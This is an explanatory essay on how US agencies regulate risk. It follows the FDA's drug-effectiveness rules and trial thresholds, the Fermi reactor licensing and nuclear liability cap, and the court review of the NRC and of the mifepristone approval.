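The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Congress authorised a review of these drugs, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to conduct it. Since 1962, manufacturers have withdrawn or relabelled thousands of prescription products that lacked evidence of safety or effectiveness, according to an archived FDA history.

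The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the law had still left patients worse off. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active chemical had never been sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a model that predicted new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

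He then checked whether the missing drugs were mostly useless. Of 80 drugs from 1960–62 that the American Medical Association had evaluated, he classed eight as ineffective or unproven, compared with two of 94 from 1964–70. He thought this improvement too statistically uncertain to credit to the law. He also tracked sales of 16 older drugs: the eight he had classed as ineffective or unproven and eight that had cheaper or better alternatives. Their market share fell by an average of 12.9% a year between their first and fourth years on sale, although four of them gained share. Overall, he estimated that the loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

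Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's model includes only the demand for drugs. Scientists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required, and better safety science may have made testing more expensive. Peltzman attributed any such effects to regulation. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

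But the British comparison partly supports Peltzman. In data he cites, the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71. American companies also developed many of the drugs sold in Britain, so the American law probably reduced the British numbers too. Grabowski and colleagues retested an earlier model in which exhausted research opportunities explained the fall. With data up to 1974, that explanation lost its statistical support, while the effect of regulation remained. Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law, which probably caused a good part of it but not all.

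Peltzman's 5–10% is harder to accept as an overall assessment of the law, because he left its effects on safety to a separate study. He also excluded combinations and copies of existing drugs, which made up about seven in eight new products before 1962. He notes that the medical association's experts were especially critical of combinations. The review of older drugs covered both kinds of product, which helps explain why it found so much to remove when Peltzman found so little waste.

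### Reputation as a source of power

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's power rests on its reputation, not just the statute. Groups such as doctors, scientists, legislators, judges, journalists, patients and drug companies judge whether the agency is competent, protects people and follows its own procedures. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide became the best-known evidence in the agency's favor. Its reputation allowed it to get companies to redesign their trials without a court order, and made politicians hesitate to attack it. Carpenter also shows that FDA reviewers had begun considering effectiveness in the 1950s, so the 1962 Act partly ratified existing practice.

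AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives a more legal explanation, that companies obey because they cannot sell a drug without approval. It says the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug is on the market, although the agency can still seek a recall. This suggests that a good reputation cannot replace control over market entry. Carpenter's argument better explains why Congress has left that control in place for so long.

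Reputation gives the public some control over officials between elections, because an agency that loses public trust risks losing its powers. But the people who watch the agency are not the same as the people who bear the risks. A reviewer who wants to protect the agency's reputation has more reason to fear approving another thalidomide than causing a delay that few patients will ever hear about.

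### Where to set the threshold

The statistical test for a successful trial involves a tradeoff between those two errors. Its false-positive rate, usually limited to 2.5%, is the chance that a useless drug passes, and its power is the chance that a working drug passes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, in one trial each.

| False-positive rate | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of approved drugs that are useless |
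|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (90% power) | 90 | About 22 | About 20% |
| 20% (same trials) | About 99 | 180 | About 65% |

Loosening the threshold lets through nine more working drugs and about 158 more useless ones. Some patients might accept that for a fatal disease with no treatment, but hardly anyone would for headaches. The FDA has often required two successful trials. With a 2.5% threshold for each, 81 working drugs would pass and probably no more than one useless one.

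The illustration also assumes that companies would test the same drugs under either rule, which they might not. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) warns that a loose threshold can draw unpromising drugs into trials. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) estimates that a trial costs $200 million. At that cost and a 2.5% threshold, a company that cared only about its average return would test a drug it knew to be useless if approval were worth more than $8 billion. At a 20% threshold, it would do so if approval were worth more than $1 billion. The 2024 paper therefore suggests that the FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs.

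Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit on false-positive approvals would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. The best limit for pancreatic cancer was 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual limit is too loose for that disease.

The method is clearest in an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They put harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), using public data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They score the side effects of any useless drug at 0.07. Withholding a working drug from a pancreatic cancer patient therefore counts as about ten times as bad as supplying a useless one, while for a prostate cancer patient it counts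 as slightly less bad. They then choose the trial size and threshold that minimise total expected harm, including harm to patients during the trial and harm from waiting for its result.

The best threshold depends heavily on what share of tested drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume half. If only one in ten works, as in the illustration, and everything else stays the same, their formula gives a best threshold for pancreatic cancer of about 4% instead of 28%. The share of drugs that work is a factual matter, and statisticians can use past trials to estimate it better.

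The harm scores contain value judgments about how bad it is to live with a disability and how much false hope a dying patient should have to risk. Montazerhodjat and Lo also count only harm to health, which leaves out the money patients and insurers spend on useless drugs, Kefauver's original complaint. Someone who gave weight to that waste would choose a stricter threshold while accepting the same medical facts.

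Scientists can work out what each threshold would do, but choosing among them is political, and the usual 2.5% is no more neutral than the alternatives. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the customary error rates came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and Congress never voted on them. Under Isakov and colleagues' approach, the FDA would at least have to state its values openly enough for patients and legislators to dispute them. The agency has so far moved only slightly in that direction. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a summary on a Columbia University statistics blog, the guidance begins with a method that calibrates the trials to a conventional false-positive rate.

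## The Fermi reactor near Detroit, 1956 to 1974

The five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed American reactors until 1975. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it responsible for both encouraging nuclear power, which meant persuading companies to build reactors, and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry.

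The first licence contested before the AEC was for a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, had formed the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) with other firms to build the reactor, which they named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that uses fast-moving neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fuel as it burns. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

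Engineers had little experience with breeder reactors. In November 1955, scientists in Idaho were testing a small government breeder, EBR-I, when an operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two ways to shut it down. The chief scientist hit the fast control, but part of the core melted within two seconds. Heat had apparently bent the fuel rods in a way that sped up the chain reaction. *Controlling the Atom*, by the NRC historians Mazuzan and Walker (1984), describes how PRDC applied two months after the accident for a permit to build a far larger reactor much closer to people.

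### The advice that leaked

The AEC sent the application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time group of outside experts. The agency had formed the committee in 1953 by merging two earlier panels, the first of which it had set up in 1947. No statute mentioned the committee, and the AEC kept its reports private.

On 6 June 1956 the committee wrote that it knew of no evidence that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without danger to the public. The members wanted to know why EBR-I had become unstable and whether the Fermi reactor's containment building would withstand a meltdown. They could not say whether research would answer these questions before PRDC's planned start-up in 1959 or 1960.

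One member, Harvey Brooks of Harvard, told AEC staff that he was about 95% confident that the proposed experiments would give the needed assurance, while some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. He worried most about the lack of a prototype, because new machines always produce surprises, often in seemingly trivial details. Brooks thought the committee should describe the danger cautiously and let the commissioners decide how much risk of an accident to accept, given the project's national importance. Kagan later defended a similar split between facts and value judgments. Dividing the work this way gave the public little control over the commissioners' judgment as long as the facts stayed secret.

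The committee's conclusions came out through a dispute over money. On 28 June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House appropriations subcommittee that he would attend the reactor's groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet approved the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the conclusions aloud to support a request for more research funds. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about them. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress.

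Anderson and the governor of Michigan both asked for the full letter. The AEC refused the governor and sent Anderson a copy on the understanding that he would keep it confidential, so he sent it back. Officials argued that advisers would be less candid if outsiders could read their advice, but Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, had given PRDC a copy in mid-June, which arguably weakened their argument. When the commissioners learned in October that PRDC had been given a copy, they released the letter.

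The AEC commissioners had granted the permit on 1 August by three votes to one, with Murray against and the fifth commissioner absent through illness. Price told them that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them. Harold Vance, who voted yes, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied on safety. But he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and he feared delaying an important programme. The permit barred PRDC from operating the reactor until it had solved them. Murray asked the other commissioners to tell the press that the vote was split, and they declined.

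The commissioners may have judged the risk correctly, but their decision had serious faults as one made on the public's behalf, because the applicant saw the main evidence against it and the people living nearby did not.

### What Congress changed in 1957

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and had his staff study its licensing. Congress passed the resulting amendments in 1957. They made the safeguards committee a statutory body and required it to review every power reactor application and publish its report. They also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. The government narrowed the committee's role in 2026.

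The AEC had opposed all of this. Its officials predicted delays and blander reports, and they thought it was enough to hold hearings on request. They gave in because Anderson had attached the amendments to an accident insurance bill that the industry badly wanted.

Representative Chet Holifield proposed going further and forbidding a licence whenever the committee's report was adverse, but the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. It would have given unelected, part-time advisers a veto over a value judgment that Brooks, at least, did not think was theirs to make. Under the version that passed, the commissioners could still overrule the committee, but they had to do so in public.

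### The unions' case

In August 1956, three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were mixed. Organized labour wanted the government to build reactors, it was an election year, and Anderson had urged Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers to step in. Reuther said he would support the reactor if it proved safe. Without the unions and their lawyers, the people at risk would probably have had no hearing.

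The AEC agreed to a hearing but let construction continue. Price warned the agency's consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC later softened this warning, but no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Halfway through the hearing, the AEC contracted to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help, so it was now supporting a project it was also judging. Congress refused to authorise the first year's money.

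In its final decision of May 1959, the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site, but only "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". The unions argued that the law required a full safety finding before construction. A federal appeals court agreed in June 1960, by two votes to one. It ordered work to stop within fifteen days, but PRDC obtained a stay and kept building.

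The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (also known as *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*). Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on the two-step licensing process. Before construction, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that the general type of reactor would be safe, and it could leave the definitive safety finding on the actual reactor until the company applied to operate it. Brennan reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve a problem during construction. He gave the usual deference to the agency's reading of its own rules, and took Congress's failure to change the procedure as acceptance of it. The Court also held that the AEC didn't need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city, and it would not assume that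 the agency would exceed its powers at the second step.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought the second step, the decision on an operating licence, would come too late. "When millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant," he wrote. The AEC had already called this fear absurd, because PRDC had known from the start that it might never get an operating licence and was risking its own money.

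Brennan's inference from Congress's silence is the weakest part of his opinion. Before the ruling, Anderson had written to the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, that the Joint Committee had held back its criticism only because the case was in court. Cox's reply defended the two-step procedure, and he had a strong practical point, since the unions' reading would have made several other permits illegal. But he also conceded that the AEC could make mistakes about safety "which no one else can correct".

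### Who was right about the second step

The AEC let the Fermi reactor start at very low power in 1963 and run at high power from the end of 1965. Between those dates, EBR-II, a government breeder that the safeguards committee had wanted to learn from, began generating electricity. The high-power approval was therefore more than a formality, and the company answered some of the 1956 questions before it ran the reactor at high power.

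On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two of the reactor's roughly 100 assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and the accident did not harm the public. The designers had added the plate late, as a safety measure. Brennan had been right that engineers can solve problems during construction, but this addition created one. The plate was the kind of seemingly trivial detail Brooks had warned about.

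The reactor ran again from 1970. In August 1972, with PRDC short of money, the AEC refused to extend its licence, and the company closed the reactor for good. This shows that the agency could refuse a licence extension, although by then refusing had very few consequences for the agency.

The commissioners may have let the reactor operate because they believed the evidence, and nothing here proves that the money already spent swayed them. But Douglas's argument doesn't depend on bad faith. The unions objected within a month of the permit and waited almost five years for a final ruling, while PRDC kept building. If the unions had won in 1961, the judges would have been ordering PRDC to abandon a costly, largely finished plant. A regulator that wants to remain free to refuse an operating license needs to hear objections before construction, or stop the work while it hears them.

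### Insurance for a catastrophe

Anderson attached his reforms to the insurance bill that became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, far more than they had ever offered for a single industrial risk, but manufacturers feared being sued for much more. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless it got protection.

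Under the Act, the government would pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. Everyone involved in building or running the reactor was free of liability beyond the combined $560 million. If the damage exceeded that amount, the victims would share the fund, and any further compensation would depend on Congress.

The $500 million limit had no technical basis. Mazuzan and Walker recount that a congressional aide proposed it as the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars, and that Anderson thought legislators would balk at an unlimited sum. The AEC had wanted no limit because nobody could estimate the worst possible loss.

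In WASH-740, a study the AEC received in March 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory tried to estimate the consequences of a major reactor accident. The study assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a major city, and considered what would happen if different amounts of radioactive material escaped in different weather conditions.

| Estimate for the worst accident studied | WASH-740 figure |
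|---|---|
| Share of radioactive fission products released | 50% |
| Deaths | 0 to 3,400 |
| Injuries | 0 to 43,000 |
| Property damage | $500,000 to about $7 billion |
| Yearly chance of a major release, per reactor | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |

At the top of that range, the $560 million fund would have covered 8% of the property damage, leaving nothing to compensate for deaths and injuries. The researchers added that extreme conditions could make the losses greater.

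WASH-740 also estimated an average of three deaths a year from 100 reactors, assuming the most pessimistic accident probability and 3,000 deaths per accident. That put each American's chance of dying from a reactor accident in a given year at about one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident. This reassuring average included millions of people who lived nowhere near a reactor. The probabilities were also guesses by the few experts willing to offer any, and the study described them as having "no demonstrable basis in fact".

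Congress had these figures when it voted. Holifield had cited the worst case in his dissent from the Joint Committee's report, where he called the bill a subsidy. On the House floor he stressed how little even experts knew about the chance of an accident. So few members attended that the House struggled to keep a quorum, and it passed the bill on a voice vote. Schoenbrod complains that legislators use delegation to avoid decisions like this one. Here they set a number themselves, though most showed little interest in it.

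### When the victims' compensation has a limit

People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas later challenged the cap, together with an environmental group and a labour union. A federal judge ruled in their favour, but the Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion, had sided with the AEC in the Fermi case as the dissenting appeals judge. No justice voted to strike down the cap, though three thought the Court should not have ruled on it.

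Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which Congress may adopt for a rational purpose such as encouraging private companies to build reactors. He also thought victims received a fair substitute for the right to sue for unlimited damages. They had a guaranteed fund, they would not have to prove negligence after a serious accident, and Congress had promised to do whatever was necessary if the fund ran out.

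The guaranteed fund was a real benefit to the reactor's neighbours. PRDC's member companies owed nothing beyond the sums they had pledged and could leave at any time, so without the fund the neighbours might have won a huge judgment that PRDC could not pay. The promise of further help was worth less, because no Congress can force a later one to spend money.

The industry did not need the cap, because the AEC's original bill would have protected companies from ruin just as well by having the government pay every valid claim above the private insurance. The cap protected the federal budget by leaving people near the plant to bear losses above it. The AEC's alternative matters a great deal to whether Congress's choice was fair, but it did not affect the constitutional case, because Burger only had to ask whether the choice was rational.

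A resident who is outvoted on a reactor can normally still claim full compensation for any harm it causes. The liability cap takes away part of that claim, again by majority vote, and the resident has consented to neither decision. The cap also makes the vote on the reactor less reliable, because a majority that must pay in full for any harm has a reason to weigh the risk honestly. Congress has since raised the cap to many billions of dollars and made the industry responsible for most of it, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

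### Splitting the AEC

Anderson had raised the idea of a separate safety agency in 1956. The AEC replied that good engineers would not want to work for a body that only regulated, and that its reviewers needed daily contact with the people developing reactors. The Joint Committee's own study found these arguments persuasive for the time being but suggested they would weaken once nuclear power became commercial.

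Congress divided the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development. The officials judging an application no longer had to promote the technology or finance the applicant's research. If that had been the law in 1957, the AEC could not have signed its contract with PRDC during the hearing.

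After the split, the applicant still knew the most about its reactor, and the NRC relied heavily on the applicant's data. Many NRC staff had come from the AEC, and in 1979 the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the agency's work. Officials can favour an industry because the law requires them to promote it, but also because they have spent their careers believing in it.

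The 1974 Act didn't deal with Douglas's objection either, since companies still built first and got their operating licence later. In 1989 the NRC introduced an alternative that combines the construction permit and operating licence. The main safety arguments then come before the company spends heavily on construction, though inspectors must still check that it built what the agency approved. This suits a design that has already been worked out in detail. PRDC had no such design in 1956, and under a rule like this it would have had to wait for the missing experiments.

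## Court review of reactor licences and of the approval of mifepristone

In the Fermi case, the Supreme Court held only that the AEC had followed the Atomic Energy Act. It did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Judges who review a licence today still leave that judgment to the agency and ask narrower questions.

| Question | What the judges look for | How far they defer to the agency |
|---|---|---|
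| May this claimant sue? | A concrete injury that the agency caused and a court could relieve, plus any extra condition in the statute | Not at all |
| Did the agency have authority? | Whether Congress gave it the power it used | Little since 2024 |
| Did it follow procedure? | Whether it took the steps the law requires | It may choose its own procedure above the legal minimum |
| Did it reason adequately? | Whether it considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice | A lot, especially on scientific predictions |

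Lawyers call the injury requirement "standing". Courts test an agency's reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. A claimant who wins on procedure or reasoning usually gets only a new decision, and the agency may reach the same result with a better explanation.

### Calvert Cliffs and environmental review

The AEC used to claim that it had no power to consider any environmental harm from a reactor except radiation. Congress ended that argument with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970. The act required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the expected harm and the alternatives before any major action affecting the environment.

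The AEC finished its rules eleven months later, and they kept this duty narrow. Its licensing boards, the three-member panels that held hearings, would consider environmental harm only if somebody raised it. In any hearing announced before 4 March 1971, nobody could raise any environmental harm except radiation. If another agency certified that a plant met its pollution standards, the board would not weigh that pollution itself.

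Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the AEC's rules, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the rules in July 1971. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act". A certificate showed only that pollution stayed below a legal limit, but Congress wanted the agency to weigh even lawful pollution against the plant's benefits. Wright also told the AEC to consider environmental harm at plants already under construction, while changes were still affordable. Douglas had made a similar point about timing in his Fermi dissent.

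Wright thought it was the court's duty to protect purposes "heralded in the halls of Congress" from getting lost in the bureaucracy. At least one legislator, Representative John Dingell of Michigan, approved. He reprinted the judgment in the Congressional Record (1971) and noted that it supported a House committee's view of the Act.

The case fits the transmission-belt theory unusually well, because Congress gave an order, the agency resisted, and a court enforced it. The AEC rewrote its rules and carried out environmental reviews for pending applications. But Wright accepted that judges probably could not overturn a licence just because they would have weighed the harm differently. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975. In 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer heavily to agencies on how much environmental study is enough.

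### Vermont Yankee and the limits of procedure

NEPA did not specify how an agency should investigate a harm that might occur centuries later. The Vermont Yankee plant would produce more than 100 pounds of radioactive waste a year, some of which had to stay isolated for hundreds of thousands of years. When the plant's owner applied for an operating licence, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted the hearing to cover this waste, but the licensing board refused.

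The AEC then tried to settle the question for all reactors at once. At a two-day hearing in February 1973, participants could make statements about the staff's study but could not cross-examine anyone. Under the resulting rule, licensing boards were to use the same table of environmental effects for every reactor's fuel. The AEC considered these effects slight. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit struck down the part on waste because it thought the procedure had not tested the evidence well enough.

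Chief Judge David Bazelon, who wrote that decision, focused on procedure because judges were better able to assess the fairness of a hearing than the scientific evidence. In a case about leaded petrol the same year, he warned that "technically illiterate judges" could not reliably review such evidence. He hoped that a good hearing would lead the experts to expose each other's mistakes.

The Supreme Court reversed Bazelon's decision without dissent in April 1978. Justice William Rehnquist (1978), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, wrote that courts generally may not demand more procedure in rulemaking than Congress did. He argued that if judges could require whatever procedures seemed best in hindsight, agencies would protect themselves by turning every rulemaking into a trial. He also doubted that more procedure always produces better evidence. He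 was probably right on both points, but judges could still overturn the waste rule if the evidence did not support it, and Bazelon thought reviewing such evidence was the task they did worst.

The same judgment covered two reactors planned at Midland, Michigan, and weakened Senator Anderson's 1957 reform, which required the safety committee to publish its reports. The committee's report on Midland mentioned "other problems" with large reactors but left readers to find them in reports on other plants. The D.C. Circuit wanted an explanation that a layperson could understand. Rehnquist replied that the committee's main job was to advise the agency, that the older reports were on public file, and that no member of the public had asked for more. His last point is weak, since residents who couldn't tell what the problems were had little reason to think them worth asking about.

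Rehnquist had a better case against the opponents' tactics. One coalition submitted 119 environmental objections and then stayed away from the later hearings. The D.C. Circuit still faulted the agency for not looking harder at the coalition's idea of saving electricity instead of building the plant.

Rehnquist wrote that "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy," and he thought judges should not reopen that choice when reviewing a licence. That is a good reason for judges not to ban reactors. But Congress had not yet decided what to do with the waste, so on that question the judges were deferring to the agency rather than to elected representatives.

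### A forecast about buried waste

The waste rule returned to the Supreme Court five years later in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983). By then the NRC had openly stated the rule's assumption that sealed, buried waste would never leak. The Court upheld the rule, again without dissent, in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. NRC staff had calculated that a meteor big enough to damage the store would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. They had no such number for the chance that the government would find a suitable site, and the NRC called the evidence on that "tentative but favorable".

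O'Connor wrote that a court must be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Two pages later she called the same assumption "a policy judgment". The assumption was surely both a prediction about salt and groundwater and a judgment about how much uncertainty to leave to later generations, and the Court deferred to both. There may be strong arguments for this "super deference" to an agency's science, as Adler (2021) accepts in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, but they cover only the prediction.

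Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, had raised a similar objection. He wanted the agency to ask directly whether to license any reactors before it had solved the waste problem, and he complained that it was hiding its answer behind a table of numbers.

The lawsuits did make more of the agency's reasoning public. The original table had no figure for the long-term storage of the most dangerous waste. By 1979 the NRC had published the main ways such storage could fail, and O'Connor noted that the agency had become "increasingly candid" about the uncertainties.

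She wrote that the choice of nuclear power belonged to Congress, its agencies, state legislatures and "ultimately, the populace as a whole". State legislatures could act on it. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and the Supreme Court upheld that law seven weeks before *Baltimore Gas*. There is still no permanent federal store for commercial reactor waste, most of which remains at the plants.

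### Who decides what a statute means

A dispute over moving that waste reached the Supreme Court in 2025, a year after the Court had stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes. From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, judges had accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute it administered if that interpretation was reasonable. Justice John Paul Stevens defended this on democratic grounds, writing that judges have no constituency, while agencies work under a president who has one.

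The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in a case about who should pay for observers on herring boats. SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* records that the vote was six to two and that courts must now decide independently whether an agency has stayed within its authority. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked whether judges should decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". That classification can determine which FDA approval process a medicine goes through.

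*Loper Bright* had less effect on review of the NRC's safety judgments than on review of agencies' legal authority. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that Congress can leave a judgment to an agency, and Congress fairly plainly did so with the statutory phrase "adequate protection". Judges still defer to the NRC's estimate of how often a pump fails, but they now decide for themselves whether a product needs a licence and what kinds of facility an agency may license.

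Courts are stricter still under the major questions doctrine. When an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance, judges look for clear authorization from Congress, and a plausible reading of broad wording is not enough. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about carbon emissions from power plants. It had reasoned similarly in 2000, when it struck down the FDA's tobacco regulation.

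The tobacco case also provides the best argument for the doctrine, because elected legislators eventually voted on the question. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco, including a licensing system for new products. But in the nine years between the ruling and that law, companies could introduce new cigarettes without FDA approval, and a more divided Congress might never have acted. Critics also object that nobody has defined "major" precisely, which leaves judges free to use the doctrine against policies they dislike.

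### Texas and the waste licence

In September 2021 the NRC licensed a private company to store used reactor fuel in Andrews County, Texas, for 40 years. The Texas legislature had just banned such storage. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, cancelled the licence in 2023. It held that no statute let the NRC license private storage away from a reactor, and it treated nuclear waste as a major question.

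The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *NRC v. Texas* (June 2025), without deciding whether the NRC had the power. Under the governing statute, only a "party" to the agency's proceeding can sue. Texas had commented on the draft environmental statement but had never applied to join the licensing proceeding, and Justice Kavanaugh held that commenting did not make it a party. A local oil and land company had applied to join, but the NRC had turned it down. The company could challenge only that refusal, and it had already done so and lost. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that an agency's rules on who may join a hearing should not determine who can sue the agency.

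The majority's rule has a sensible purpose, because an agency can answer an objection only if it hears it in time. But the objection here was that Congress had never given the NRC the power it was using. Courts are supposed to be best at enforcing the limits Congress sets, yet an elected state government could not get a ruling on this objection because it had skipped a procedural step.

### Mifepristone in the courts

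Mifepristone blocks a hormone needed for pregnancy, and patients take it with a second drug, misoprostol, to end an early pregnancy. The FDA approved it in 2000 for use in the first seven weeks of pregnancy and required three clinic visits. In 2016 the agency extended the limit to ten weeks, required only one visit and let health workers other than doctors prescribe the drug. It stopped enforcing the requirement for that visit in 2021, during the pandemic, and in 2023 it formally allowed telehealth prescriptions and delivery by post. According to NHPR's *The Supreme Court keeps abortion pill mifepristone available by telehealth* (2026), most American abortions now involve the two drugs, and a quarter of abortions are provided through telemedicine.

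A group of anti-abortion doctors sued the FDA in Amarillo, Texas, where one judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, hears almost every case. In April 2023 he suspended the FDA's approval of mifepristone, more than 22 years after the agency had granted it. He relied partly on two studies that their publisher retracted the following year. The Supreme Court kept his order from taking effect, and the Fifth Circuit later left the 2000 approval in place but ruled against the looser conditions of 2016 and 2021. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court allows access to abortion pill, unanimously rejecting Texas challenge* (2024) describes how drug companies that had nothing to do with abortion also worried about letting a judge overturn a long-standing approval.

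In June 2024 all nine justices agreed that the doctors lacked standing, so the Court never considered whether the FDA had good reasons for loosening the conditions. The doctors did not prescribe mifepristone, and the FDA did not require them to do anything. They argued that they might have to treat other doctors' patients for complications, but Justice Kavanaugh found this too speculative and noted that federal law already let them refuse to take part in abortions. He told them to take their objections to the executive branch and Congress, and accepted that sometimes nobody may have standing to challenge a government decision.

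Louisiana, which bans abortion with narrow exceptions, then tried to show the injury that had been missing from the earlier case. The state claims that pills sent by post cause thousands of unlawful abortions there each year and have cost its Medicaid programme tens of thousands of dollars, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds mail access to abortion pill mifepristone for now*. A district judge paused the case in April 2026 while the FDA reviewed the drug's safety. On 1 May the Fifth Circuit restored the in-person requirement for the whole country, including states where abortion is legal. On 14 May the Supreme Court blocked that order while the case continues, with Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissenting.

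The FDA, which Louisiana was suing, took no position before the Supreme Court. Some of its former leaders and the drug industry's trade group defended its process in its place. Back in the Fifth Circuit, the agency opposed restoring the in-person requirement, according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. A new panel heard the case on 9 September. The judges asked, among other things, whether Louisiana had standing, as CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year* reports. The panel had apparently not ruled by mid-October.

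The FDA expects to finish its safety review of mifepristone by mid-December and publish a report by March 2027. It disclosed these dates because a court ordered it to report on its progress, according to Watermark Out News' *Feds unlikely to change abortion pill policy before next year* (2026). But the Trump administration has used the unfinished review as a reason to delay several lawsuits. Mary Ziegler, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, expects politics to guide the review more than science. Voters in November's congressional elections will not yet know what the FDA has decided.

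Both sides also claim to be defending democracy. Nearly two dozen Democratic-led states argued that the Fifth Circuit had put the choices of states with abortion bans above their own. A similar number of Republican-led states supported Louisiana, whose legislature passed a ban that doctors in other states can get around by mailing the drug. Judges cannot settle this conflict by enforcing the drug law, because Congress wrote it to ensure that drugs are safe and effective and did not make the FDA responsible for state abortion policy.

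### When the agency refuses

A company has standing to sue when an agency rejects its product, because the refusal is an injury. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (April 2025), two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids challenged refusals under the 2009 tobacco law, which requires applicants to show that a new product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The companies complained that the FDA had suggested they might not need long-term studies, then rejected their applications for lacking evidence as strong as those studies would provide.

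The Fifth Circuit agreed with the companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FDA's decisions were consistent enough with its earlier guidance. The FDA had also called marketing plans critical and then declined to look at the companies' plans. The justices sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether that mistake made any difference.

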